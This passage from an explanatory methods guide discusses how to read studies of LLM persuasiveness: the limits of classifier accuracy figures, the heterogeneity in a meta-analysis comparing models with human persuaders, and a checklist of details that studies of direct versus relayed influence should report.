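A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports that human evaluators found its classifier of persuasion techniques correct 87.3% of the time. To correct a rate calculated from the classifier's labels, a reader would also need to know how often the classifier missed a technique and how often it found one that wasn't there.

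### When studies disagree

Studies can differ in the same way as topics. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so there was no detectable difference.

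The estimates behind that average differed widely, and about 76% of the variation between them (a statistic called I²) was beyond what chance would explain. The studies ranged from single messages by GPT-3 to conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their outcomes included policy support, quiz answers and, for two of the 12 estimates, only ratings of how effective a message seemed. The search ended in May 2025, before the trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models beat elite debaters. The result is best read as a summary of a mixed set of older comparisons, not as evidence that current models and people are equally persuasive.

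Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement between studies. The model, the topic area and the choice between a single message and a conversation made no significant difference separately, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation. However, that analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and it implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were held constant. The researchers warn that it may be overfitted to chance patterns in these 12 results. They also count five interactive comparisons when describing the studies but four in one of their analyses, and with so few results, misclassifying a single study could affect the findings.

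A larger sample within one study can't settle this kind of disagreement. A replication with new topics, a different target population and a current model would be better evidence of whether a result generalizes than running the original design with ten times as many participants.

### What to state

To compare direct with indirect influence, a reader needs:

- the exact outcome question, the threshold for a switch, and when the target answered;
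- the version of every model, the dates of the runs, the sampling settings and the full prompts, including the intermediary's;
- what the target could see in each arm, including the apparent author, the number of turns and the average length of the text;
- the number of topics, prompt wordings, model pairs and runs per arm, not only the total;
- the baseline, direct and relayed rates, both effects in percentage points, and the retained share with its interval;
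- whether the effects cover all runs with the instruction, only runs in which the persuader tried, or runs that try only when told, with refusals and exclusions for each arm;
- how the intervals allow for shared topics, which comparisons the researchers chose in advance, and how many they made altogether;
- the judge's misses and false alarms in each arm, measured against human labels, and how far the human readers agreed with each other.
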